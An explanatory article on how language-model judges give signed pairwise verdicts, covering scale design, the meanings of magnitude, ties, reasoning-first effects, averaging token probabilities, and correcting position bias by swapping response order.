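# Signed pairwise verdicts from language model judges: what the sign and the magnitude tell you

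## What a signed verdict is and what its magnitude could mean

Developers of language models often have to decide which of two responses is better, for example when they test a new version of a model against the old one. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to a judge, which is a language model that evaluates other models' responses. A judge can grade a single response, or it can read two responses to the same prompt and return a verdict on the pair. Some judges give that verdict as one signed number.

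Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" Response A reads, "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas." Response B reads, "The warm air in the kitchen makes it swell." The judge is instructed to compare them on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour A, negative scores favour B, and zero is a tie. It returns a signed score of +2. The sign shows that the judge prefers A. The magnitude is the score without its sign, here 2, and people who collect such scores want it to express confidence or strength of preference.

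The letters A and B label the responses, and slots are the positions in which the judge sees them. Response A can be in the first slot on one run and in the second on the next. The distinction matters because many judges favour one slot regardless of which response is in it, a fault called position bias.

The 2 in +2 is harder to interpret than the plus sign. It could mean that the yeast answer is a good deal better, that the judge is fairly sure, that most people would choose the yeast answer, or that the judge would choose it again if asked again. These are different claims, and how a score was produced does not always settle which one applies.

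### Four forms of signed score

The most direct way to get a signed score is to ask the judge for one. One method in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) has the judge pick a point on a 7-point preference scale, which has as many points as a scale from −3 to +3. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine judges' ratings, converts pairwise ratings into signed preferences and discards any that are missing, out of range or impossible to parse. The judge can also give the sign and magnitude separately. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for A, B or a tie, which supplies the sign, and a confidence rating, which supplies the magnitude.

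Other judges answer in words, which a program then turns into numbers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that compares every model with a fixed baseline model. Its judge must finish with one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. The natural coding runs from +2 to −2, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page puts the same verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's *Grader* page, which documents the pairwise judge in the company's evaluation tool Vally, also uses a scale from 0 to 1: "much-better" for A scores 1.0, "slightly-better" for A scores 0.75, "equal" scores 0.5, and "much-better" for B scores 0.

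A signed score can also be a difference between two grades. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) have a judge grade both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The score is A's grade minus B's, averaged over the six criteria. If A gets 9 for factuality and B gets 3, that criterion contributes +6 to the average. The judge can also grade each response in a separate run, without seeing the other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call this single answer grading and warn that it may miss subtle differences between two responses.

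The last form starts from a probability. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, prompt a judge to write down the probability that B is better. One can also skip the writing and look inside the model. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it computes a raw score, a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. With the logits zA and zB, the probability of A is

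p = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB)).

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control* restricts the calculation to these two tokens because, over the full vocabulary, some of the probability would go to tokens such as "The", which express no preference. If zA exceeds zB by 1.1, p is 0.75. The signed score can be either 2p − 1, which here is +0.5, or the difference between the logits, which here is 1.1. Both are zero at a tie and positive when A is ahead.

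Anyone who mixes data from several of these sources should check the direction of the scale first, because the conventions conflict. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset collected at NVIDIA, human annotators use a scale from −3 to +3 on which negative numbers favour the first response. The table converts some common formats to the convention of the bread example.

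| Source | Raw answer | Tie | Signed score (positive favours A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Arena-Hard | 1 (strongly A) to 5 (strongly B) | 3 | 3 − answer |
| Microsoft, Vally | 0 (B) to 1 (A) | 0.5 | 4 × (answer − 0.5) |
| Wang and colleagues, human labels | −3 (first response) to +3 (second response) | 0 | answer with its sign reversed |
| Kargi and Salinas, graded criteria | −9 (B) to +9 (A) | 0 | answer unchanged |
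| Li and colleagues, stated probability | probability from 0 to 1 that B is better | 0.5 | 1 − 2 × answer |

These conversions correct only the sign. A score of +1 is still the strongest possible verdict in the last row and a weak one in the row above it.

### From human labels to machine verdicts

Graded comparisons are older than language model judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts and paid people to compare summaries two at a time. The labellers used a 9-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The reward model learned to predict only which summary the labeller preferred. The researchers used the confidence values mainly to check quality.

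Three years later Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models as judges. In their pairwise comparisons the judge named a winner or declared a tie, so the verdict had no magnitude. Li and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard's five labels in 2024 so that a heavy loss would count against a model more than a narrow one, which is impossible if the judge only names a winner. The labels are still in use. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tests variants of the Arena-Hard prompt, including one that removes the judge's explanation and keeps the five labels. Vally applies the idea to everyday software testing, where a developer runs an old and a new version of a system on the same tasks and a judge compares the results.

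Stiennon's labellers reported how confident they were, while the later judges in Arena-Hard and Vally report how much better one response is. Both kinds of answer become the magnitude of a signed number.

### Four readings of the magnitude

Tool builders mostly use the magnitude to mean the size of the quality gap. Microsoft defines it that way, and Kargi and Salinas contrast a win by 8 to 2 with a win by 9 to 8. In Kargi and Salinas's data, magnitudes do grow with the gap, at least on average. They sorted models into quarters by the ratings that human voters had given them. The median difference between the judges' scores was about 0.61 when two models from the top quarter met, and about 1.54 when a model from the top quarter met one from the bottom quarter.

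Such magnitudes have no fixed unit. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor mostly gave scores near −2 and +2, while those from another gave scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. If training is the cause, the same gap between two responses gets a 2 from one group and a 1 from the other.

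A magnitude can instead stand for the chance that the verdict is right. This requires a correct answer, which the bread question has. Where no answer key exists, a trusted person's choice has to stand in for one, and Stiennon and colleagues used their own choices. For each labeller, they looked for the point on the 9-point scale above which that labeller's choices should match the researchers' 80 percent of the time. Separate points made sense because one labeller's 7 could mean the same as another's 8. The match between stated confidence and how often verdicts are right is called calibration, and neither human nor machine raters have it automatically.

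Li and colleagues, who work on calibrated judges, say the number should be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers B. An even split then means that the question is contentious, and an 80 to 20 split means that the preference is clear but not unanimous. When the number is read as a probability of correctness, 0.5 means that the judge can't tell whether B is better. Under Li and colleagues' definition, even a judge that predicts the public's preferences perfectly should report 0.5 when the public is evenly divided.

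*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) offers some evidence that a current model's probabilities can work like this. Its authors judged 300 comparisons and grouped them by the probability that gpt-6-luna gave to its favourite answer. If two people each pick the favourite with probability p, they agree with each other with probability p² + (1 − p)², because either both pick it or both reject it. At p = 0.9, the highest value in the experiment, the formula gives 82 percent, and the authors agreed 82 percent of the time. On the comparisons where the model's probability was lowest, the expected figure was 52 percent and the actual one was 55 percent. The match is close, but it rests on a few hundred comparisons, all judged by the paper's authors rather than a broader group of people.

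Finally, the magnitude may describe only how likely the rater is to give the same answer again. *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences* (2019) uses this reading for people who rank pairs of images. Its model assumes that people who are "not confident" will repeat their choice half the time, those who are "somewhat confident" 75 percent of the time, and those who are "very confident" always. With a language model, one can estimate repeatability by asking ten times and counting the answers. High repeatability doesn't show that a verdict is right, because a judge with a length bias, which is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content warrants, may choose the longer response all ten times.

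The four quantities usually rise and fall together. When one response is much better, most people tend to vote for it, and a judge tends to pick it correctly and repeatedly. This is probably why so many prompts don't specify what the number means. The quantities differ noticeably only for particular pairs of responses.

Imagine two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" that are identical except that response B spells the city "Canbera". The gap in quality is tiny, but a verdict for A is almost certainly right, nearly everyone would agree with it, and a competent judge would return it every time. On a scale from −3 to +3, the score should be +1 if the magnitude measures the gap in quality, and +3 if it measures the probability that the verdict is right, how widely people would agree with it, or how consistently the judge would return it.

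Suppose a beginner asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. Response A says, "No. The first three pages are dead weight. Cut them and open at the funeral." Response B praises the dialogue and gently suggests that the story might begin at the funeral. Half of all readers find the blunt reply far more useful, and the other half find it needlessly harsh. Each reader sees a large gap, but if half would answer +3 and half −3, the average is zero, the same as for two replies that nobody could tell apart. About 50 percent of people would agree with a verdict for either response, and the chance that the verdict is right has no clear value until somebody decides whose taste counts, yet a judge might still return +2 on every run.

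Real data contain such pairs. Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary caught the gist but contained a mistake, and the other was accurate but missed the point. Four workers chose the first and three chose the second. Pairs that divide people more sharply may never reach a published dataset. Wang and colleagues dropped every task whose three closest annotations still differed by more than two points, so they were likely to drop a pair with firm supporters on both sides.

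A small model makes the contrast between the typo and the short story exact. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, split a preference into a direction and a strength, and they let the amount of noise in people's choices vary from prompt to prompt. If rA and rB are the qualities of the two responses and q is the noise for that prompt, then

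probability that A wins = σ((rA − rB) / q),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Put the typo at a gap of 0.2 with noise of 0.05, and A wins with probability 0.98. Put the short story at a gap of 2 with noise of 8, and the figure is 0.56. The gap is ten times larger and the probability far lower. The formula also shows what nobody can recover from win probabilities alone. Multiply the gap and the noise by the same factor and the probability stays put, so a figure of 0.88 fits a gap of 0.2 with noise of 0.1 as well as it fits a gap of 4 with noise of 2. (The model does treat disagreement as noise around one shared gap, which suits hesitant raters better than two camps with firm and opposite tastes.)

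Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether the strength of people's labels predicts agreement on direction. In the HelpSteer3 data, they held back one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all chose the same direction. The held-back vote matched that direction in 96.35 percent of votes where the preference was weakest and in every vote where it was strongest. Stronger labels therefore go with more reproducible directions, but the difference is small, and the restriction to unanimous cases raises all the rates. The test cannot show whether the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3, whether the labels are calibrated confidence, or whether a strong label reflects a large gap or merely little noise.

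### What the sign leaves open

The sign is simpler than the magnitude, but it only ranks the two responses against each other. If response A names Sydney as the capital of Australia and response B names Vienna, a judge may reasonably return +3 in favor of A, even though both are wrong. Human studies have long allowed for such cases. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) lets listeners who compare two synthetic voices answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of naming a winner. HelpSteer3's annotators could mark that neither response was valid, and Wang and colleagues removed any sample with even one such mark. A signed score cannot record these answers. It is zero whether both responses are excellent, both are useless, or the judge could not decide.

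The sign also doesn't give the reason for the preference. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), a rule that always picks the wordier response matches 79 percent of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 27 percent in PPE Best-of-K. Correctness is more consistent, predicting the winner more often than not in all 17 of the study's datasets. But when a long, correct response wins, the plus sign is the same whether length or correctness decided the verdict. Anyone who needs the reason has to collect it separately, as Microsoft does by requiring the judge to submit its reasoning and a winner for each criterion.

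## Choosing the scale and reading the answer off it

Anyone who collects signed scores has to decide how many steps the scale has, whether it includes a tie, whether the judge reasons before it answers, and whether to use the judge's single answer or an average over the answers it might have given. The last choice affects the other three.

Take Arena-Hard's five labels, coded from +2 to −2. When the judge is about to write its verdict, it has a probability for each label. Suppose the probabilities for one pair are these:

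| Verdict | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The mode is the most probable verdict, here 0. A judge that always writes its most probable token, a setting called greedy decoding, reports a tie. The mean weights every verdict by its probability:

0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.08 × (−1) + 0.02 × (−2) = +0.68.

The mean favours A because the judge assigned 55 percent of its probability to the two verdicts for A and 10 percent to the two for B. Sampling a verdict from these probabilities instead would favour A in about 55 runs out of 100, produce a tie in 35 and favour B in 10.

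### How many steps

A long scale helps only if the judge uses it. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested this on filtering training data, where a judge scores candidate responses and a program keeps the best. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. In three of the formats, the judge saw one response at a time and answered with accept or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, or a grade from 0 to 100. In the fourth, it compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt and gave a verdict from +2 to −2. In the fifth, a tournament, it compared every pair of responses to the same prompt, and the program averaged the verdicts into a score for each response. The judges answered without reasoning, and the researchers took the mode.

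To measure how much of a scale a judge uses, draw two responses at random and ask how likely they are to have the same score. If a share pᵢ of the responses gets score i, that chance is the sum of the squares pᵢ². Gondara and colleagues call it the tie probability. (It concerns equal scores anywhere on the scale, so it is different from the share of zeros on a signed scale.) The number of effective levels is its inverse:

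effective levels = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

If a judge uses all five grades equally often, the sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and the scale has five effective levels. If it gives 80 percent of responses a 4 and 5 percent each of the other grades, the sum is 0.65, and the scale has about one and a half effective levels.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts where several responses share the top score |
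|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| −2 to +2 against a fixed response | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament, averaged | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The ranges span the three judges. A related count based on entropy, which gives more weight to rarely used scores, yields 9.1 to 12.4 levels for the 0–100 scale, so the scale effectively has roughly 7 to 12 levels. That is two to three times as many effective levels as a 1–5 scale has, from twenty times as many numbers. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values. Multiples of five made up 75 percent of Nemotron's grades, 96 percent of Qwen's and nearly all of DeepSeek's, and just four grades (85, 75, 45 and 65) accounted for 70 percent of DeepSeek's.

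The fourth row is the closest to an ordinary signed score, and its five labels are effectively equivalent to about three or four. The design probably makes this figure a little too low, because 26 percent of the comparisons were between the fixed response and itself, where zero is a reasonable answer.

Ties matter in Gondara and colleagues' application because the program selects the highest-scoring response to each prompt and breaks ties at random. With DeepSeek as the judge, the program picked a response that GPT-4 had also rated best in 51 percent of prompts using accept or reject, 58 percent using 1–5 grades and 61 percent using 0–100 grades, compared with 36 percent for random choice. Gondara and colleagues then trained 66 copies of a small model on different selections of the data. Selected data often beat random data, but no format beat another under more than one of four evaluation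 judges. Accept or reject did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but most of the margins were too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. A finer scale clearly changed which responses the program kept, but its benefit to the trained model remains unproven.

Some agreement measures can hide the drawbacks of a coarse scale. On Kendall's τb, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, the accept-or-reject scale came first for two of the three judges. Suppose the correct order is a, b, c and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. τb is about 0.82, but a program that must pick one response picks a only half the time. The variant τa is 0.67 because it gives no credit for the pair that the judge left undecided. Gondara and colleagues recommend τa for this reason.

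Other tests of separate grades also give little support to very long scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models matched people most closely on 0–5. *Judging the Judges* (2026) averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. On a set of medical conversations, a pair of its judges did slightly better with five levels (0.263) than with seven (0.254).

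Separate grades also tend to cluster. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that responses people would want to keep often scored above 8 on a 1–10 scale, and rejected ones only slightly lower. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used about 20 distinct grades and gave both responses the same grade in 67 percent of pairs, whereas direct comparison almost always produced a winner. Subtracting separate grades to get signed scores will therefore produce many zeros that mean only that the grades were too coarse.

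For direct comparisons, the best evidence on the number of steps comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. (This is a different Wang from the HelpSteer3 author.) They offered judges two verdicts (A or B), three (with a tie) or five (with strong and slight preferences), and averaged the verdicts, weighting each by its probability. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A tie counts as half correct.

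| Verdicts offered | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 74.2 | 68.6 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Three | 73.2 | 66.3 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Five | 70.0 | 58.5 | 88.8 | 89.5 |

The small Llama model did four to ten points worse with extra steps, while GPT-4o did almost the same. Both models date from the summer of 2024, and since the harm was smaller for the stronger model, it may be smaller still for current judges.

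These figures measure only the sign. Wang and colleagues also compared the size of the judges' numbers with the average human vote on MT-Bench, where several people voted on each pair of conversations. GPT-4o's squared error without reasoning fell from 0.101 on a two-verdict scale to 0.087 on a five-verdict scale, so the finer scale gave a better magnitude. On RewardBench the error rose from 0.077 to 0.106. Every pair there has one labelled winner, so a judge adds to its error whenever it calls the right response only slightly better.

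Wang and colleagues recommend few steps and Gondara and colleagues recommend more, but they read the judge's answer in different ways. Wang and colleagues averaged the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Even with only two verdicts, this average can take any value between "certainly B" and "certainly A", so more steps add little resolution and make the judge's question harder. Gondara and colleagues took single answers, which can't be finer than the scale. They note that averaging would make both accept or reject and the 1–5 scale almost continuous. Their advice to prefer a 1–5 or 0–100 scale over accept or reject also comes from grading items separately rather than comparing them. Both of their comparative formats used the same five verdicts and suffered from position bias, so their experiment can't show whether a signed scale should have three, five or seven steps.

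### Whether to allow a tie

Wang and colleagues found that allowing a tie as a third verdict lowered Llama's accuracy by one or two points and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. But a tie could never be the right answer in these tests, because RewardBench labels a winner in every pair, and for accuracy on MT-Bench the researchers kept only pairs on which all the human raters had agreed on a winner. The results therefore don't measure how much a tie option helps when two responses are equally good.

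A tie option matters less when the score is computed from probabilities. A judge that must choose between A and B can give each about 0.5, which puts the signed score 2p − 1 near zero, whereas a single answer from the same judge would count as a full vote for one side. *Judging the Judges* uses a prompt that requires the judge to pick exactly one response even if both are similar. In Gondara and colleagues' study, two of the three judges answered "tie" more than 95 percent of the time when both responses were the same text, and a forced choice would have turned all those ties into preferences.

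Judges don't always use a neutral answer when they have one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that check claims against evidence and can answer that the evidence conflicts. Four current models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21 to 48 percent of the claims that human annotators had labelled as conflicting, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and demonstrated it three times. When Xu asked two of the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way. Fact-checking differs from comparing responses, but the result is a reason to treat a low number of ties with some suspicion.

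The meaning of zero also depends on the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. The researchers suspect that the models treated zero as "neutral" rather than as halfway between harmless and very toxic. Zero is meant to be neutral when a judge compares two responses, so this error is less likely there. Longer prompts that described the steps reduced the problem, and a signed scale for comparisons can include such descriptions too. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 on the two seven-step scales, but these too were ratings of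 single sentences, not comparisons.

### Whether the judge reasons first

Having a judge reason before it answers can improve the sign of its verdict but damage the magnitude. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used a language model to decide which of two responses was less harmful, then trained a second model on the resulting probabilities. When the judge answered directly, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated and worked much better as training labels than zeros and ones. When it reasoned step by step first, it usually named the better response before giving its final answer, so the probability of that answer was near 0 or 1, however close the comparison had been.

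Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20 to 80 percent improved the results slightly, and 40 to 60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower one. Without clamping, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. But clamping doesn't restore the lost information. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.9999 both become 0.6, which is +0.2 as a signed score. Since nearly all the probabilities were extreme, nearly every pair ended up at +0.2 or −0.2, which left the labels with a sign but almost no usable magnitude.

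Wang and colleagues measured how reasoning changes the spread of a judge's verdicts. They rescaled the verdicts to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over them. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from MT-Bench, the standard deviation averaged 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. In a single two-way choice, 0.114 corresponds to a probability of about 98.7 percent for the favourite, and 0.012 to more than 99.9 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.331 to 0.186. After reasoning, the mean is often nearly the same as the mode, so there is little reason to calculate the mean.

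The same study found that reasoning also often lowered accuracy. When judges graded the responses and the researchers took means, answering directly was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. When judges named the winner instead, reasoning usually helped the small models but did not always help GPT-4o. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings and also found that asking for an explanation reduced agreement with people. The judges were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, none of which had been trained to reason at length, and Salinas et al. warned that reasoning models might change the conclusion.

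Newer tests suggest that such training does change it, at least for the sign. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60 to 79 percent on RewardBench's hard chat questions, and from 77 to 96 percent on its mathematics and coding questions. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent on the hard chat questions either way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, although a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons.

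Whether a judge reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models mark answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, and accuracy differed by about 0.1 percentage points between low and medium reasoning effort. The judges were given the correct answer, so the task probably required less reasoning.

None of this contradicts the finding about spread, because Jayarao and colleagues looked only at each run's verdict and not at its probabilities. Their gains therefore don't show whether the magnitude is still informative after the model reasons. For a current reasoning model, the evidence supports reasoning first when the sign is the main concern, but it gives no reason to trust the probability of the final token as a magnitude.

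### A single answer or the average

Wang and colleagues compared the mode with the mean in 120 cases: four judges, three ways of asking, with and without reasoning, on five test sets. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them. Ties explain most of the difference. When GPT-4o graded responses separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the modes were equal for 17 percent of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean still picked the right response 72 percent of the time. Where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. (For verdicts on pairs, part of the mean's advantage came from combining the two orders of presentation before reading off an answer.)

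On a 99-grade scale, GPT-4o's modes were equal for 20 percent of the pairs, slightly more than on the 9-grade scale. The model gave round numbers much higher probability than their neighbors. In one test, it gave a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it only 0.002. The means, rounded to whole numbers, were equal for just 3 percent of the pairs.

A weakness of the mean is that it depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.20 to +2, 0.35 to a tie and 0.45 to −1. The mean is −0.05. If "significantly better" counts as 3 instead of 2, the mean becomes +0.15 and the winner changes. Nothing in the judge's output shows which coding is right. Allowing only two verdicts avoids the problem, since any coding that treats A and B symmetrically gives the same sign.

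The probability of a verdict may be split across several tokens, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies judges that answer yes or no, adds up the probabilities of all tokens for the same verdict before comparing the two verdicts. Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. That is enough for two verdicts, but when Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one of 99 grades without reasoning, the visible grades covered only about 88 to 90 percent of the probability.

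Signed numbers are also awkward because they can take more than one token. *Judging the Judges* used single-digit grades because its method reads one token, and a grade of 10 can take two. A minus sign can also be a separate token, and then the first token of "−2" gives the direction but not the strength. It is easier to give each verdict a one-token name, such as a letter from P to T, and convert the letters to numbers afterwards.

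A judge's first token may not be its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began their answers with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on fewer than 3 percent. In those cases, comparing the probabilities of A and B at the first token picked whichever response came first in the prompt. Less often, on up to 5.5 percent of pairs, a judge opened with one letter and then reasoned to the other. Checking how often a judge starts with its verdict requires no human labels and is worth doing before relying on first-token probabilities.

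### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many services don't return token probabilities, and these may not help much with reasoning models anyway. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that models that always reason could not give a verdict within a ten-token limit, because their reasoning used all ten tokens. When token probabilities are missing or unhelpful, the verdict can only be read from the text of the answer.

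If only the sign matters, it is better to ask for A, B or a tie and let the judge reason. Repeating the question adds little accuracy for the extra computation. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several direct answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, at three times the computation, accuracy rose by less than two points in every category. Turning on reasoning took less computation and usually raised accuracy far more.

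If the magnitude matters too, five labelled verdicts are a reasonable choice, with each label described in the prompt. Averaging the signed scores from several runs with random sampling estimates the mean that the hidden probabilities would have given. It also recovers some of the spread that reasoning removes, because each run reasons afresh and close comparisons can end differently. Bai and colleagues similarly averaged the probabilities from five separate chains of reasoning, which improved accuracy a little.

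The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference you need to detect. In the example at the start of this section's calculation, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the average of n runs has a standard error of about 1/√n. Ten runs give a mean of 0.68 with a standard error of 0.32, just enough to distinguish it from zero. Detecting a true mean of 0.2 with the same spread would take about 100 runs. For most purposes, that money is better spent on more pairs.

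When the budget allows only one run per pair, the judge can grade both responses from 0 to 10 in the same answer, and the signed score is the difference between the grades. Salinas and colleagues found that this format appeared most often among their 100 best configurations, ahead of a five-label scale and a single preference number from 0 to 1. They measured how often the judge agreed with people about the winner, so the result supports the sign of the difference more than its size. It also comes from the older models.

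A trial on a few hundred pairs will show whether the judge uses the levels that the chosen format offers. The effective number of levels can be calculated from how often each signed score occurs. If a seven-step scale has only about two effective levels, the magnitude carries almost no information, and clearer labels or repeated runs are worth trying before the full collection. Gondara and colleagues also advise publishing the exact wording of the format, the rule for picking the answer and the share of verdicts that the program could read. Keeping the raw answers lets researchers change the coding later without running the judge again.

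## Swapping the order to remove position bias

Suppose a judge compares the two bread answers with the yeast answer in the first slot and returns +1. The judge may prefer the yeast answer, or it may favour whatever is in the first slot. Judging the pair again in the opposite order can distinguish these explanations, because the sign will flip if the judge prefers the yeast answer but stay the same if it favours the first slot.

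In 2023 Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of two responses could change a judge's verdict, and they proposed running both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that swaps changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts in that study and a later one by Shi and colleagues.

### Separating preference from slot bias

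For the derivation, let v be a raw score in which a positive number favours the response in the first slot, whichever response that is. Response A is in the first slot in the original order and in the second slot after the swap. Let q be the judge's preference for A and b its preference for the first slot. Gondara and colleagues write the two scores as

v1 = q + b (original order)

v2 = −q + b (swapped order).

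The sign of q changes because a judge that prefers A has to favour the second slot once A is there. Subtracting and adding the equations gives

q = (v1 − v2) / 2 and b = (v1 + v2) / 2.

Suppose v1 is +2 and v2 is +1. Both scores favour the first slot, so the judge chose A in the original order and B after the swap. The formulas give q = +0.5, a slight preference for A, and b = +1.5, a much stronger preference for the first slot.

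The corrected signed score is q, and a positive q favours A. Averaging the raw scores without reversing the sign of the second gives b, the position bias, instead. If your software has already converted both scores so that positive favours A, their average is q and half their difference is b.

The two orders give opposite verdicts whenever b is larger than q in absolute value, so a modest bias changes the verdict on close pairs but not on clear ones. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding in *Judging the Judges* (2025, not the 2026 paper with the same main title discussed earlier) that sensitivity to order depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. It also fits results from Norman and colleagues, who found that swapping changed an average of 9.9 percent of verdicts on MT-Bench's conversations and 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with correct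 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best judges on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench, presumably because they could see a clear difference between right and wrong answers.

When the judge gives a probability p that A is better, the correction uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the difference between the logits for A and B. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Suppose the log-odds in favour of A are 3 in the original order and −1 after the swap. Their average, 1, is the preference, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that A is better. Half their difference, 2, is the slot bias.

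Averaging the probabilities themselves, here 0.95 and 0.27, gives a different answer, 0.61. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that this average still depends on the bias. It always falls on the correct side of 0.5, but the signed score 2p − 1 shrinks from +0.46 to +0.22. Averaged probabilities also generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and derives win probabilities from differences in strength.

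Averaging log-odds works poorly for a judge that reasons before it answers, because its final probabilities are often extreme. If the probability of A is 0.9999 in one order and 0.1 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives a combined probability of 0.97, even though the two verdicts contradict each other. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, which reflects the disagreement better.

### Where the correction fails

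The formulas treat all steps on the scale as equal, and Gondara and colleagues warn that they can be wrong near its ends. On a scale from −2 to +2, a judge with q = +2 and b = +1 should return +3 in the original order but can only return +2. After the swap it returns −1, so the formulas give q = +1.5 and b = +0.5, both too small. If q were +3, the judge would return +2 and −2, and the formulas would give b = 0, so a biased judge can seem unbiased on a set of pairs in which one answer is much better than the other.

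A very strong bias can also hide the preference. If the judge returns +2 in both orders, q is zero even if the judge would have preferred A without the bias. The cut-off can shrink q, even to zero, but can't reverse its sign.

The bias may also vary from pair to pair. Swapping every pair still removes it, as long as the bias is the same in both orders of a given pair. If you instead estimate an average b from a sample and subtract it from scores collected in only one order, each pair gets the wrong correction.

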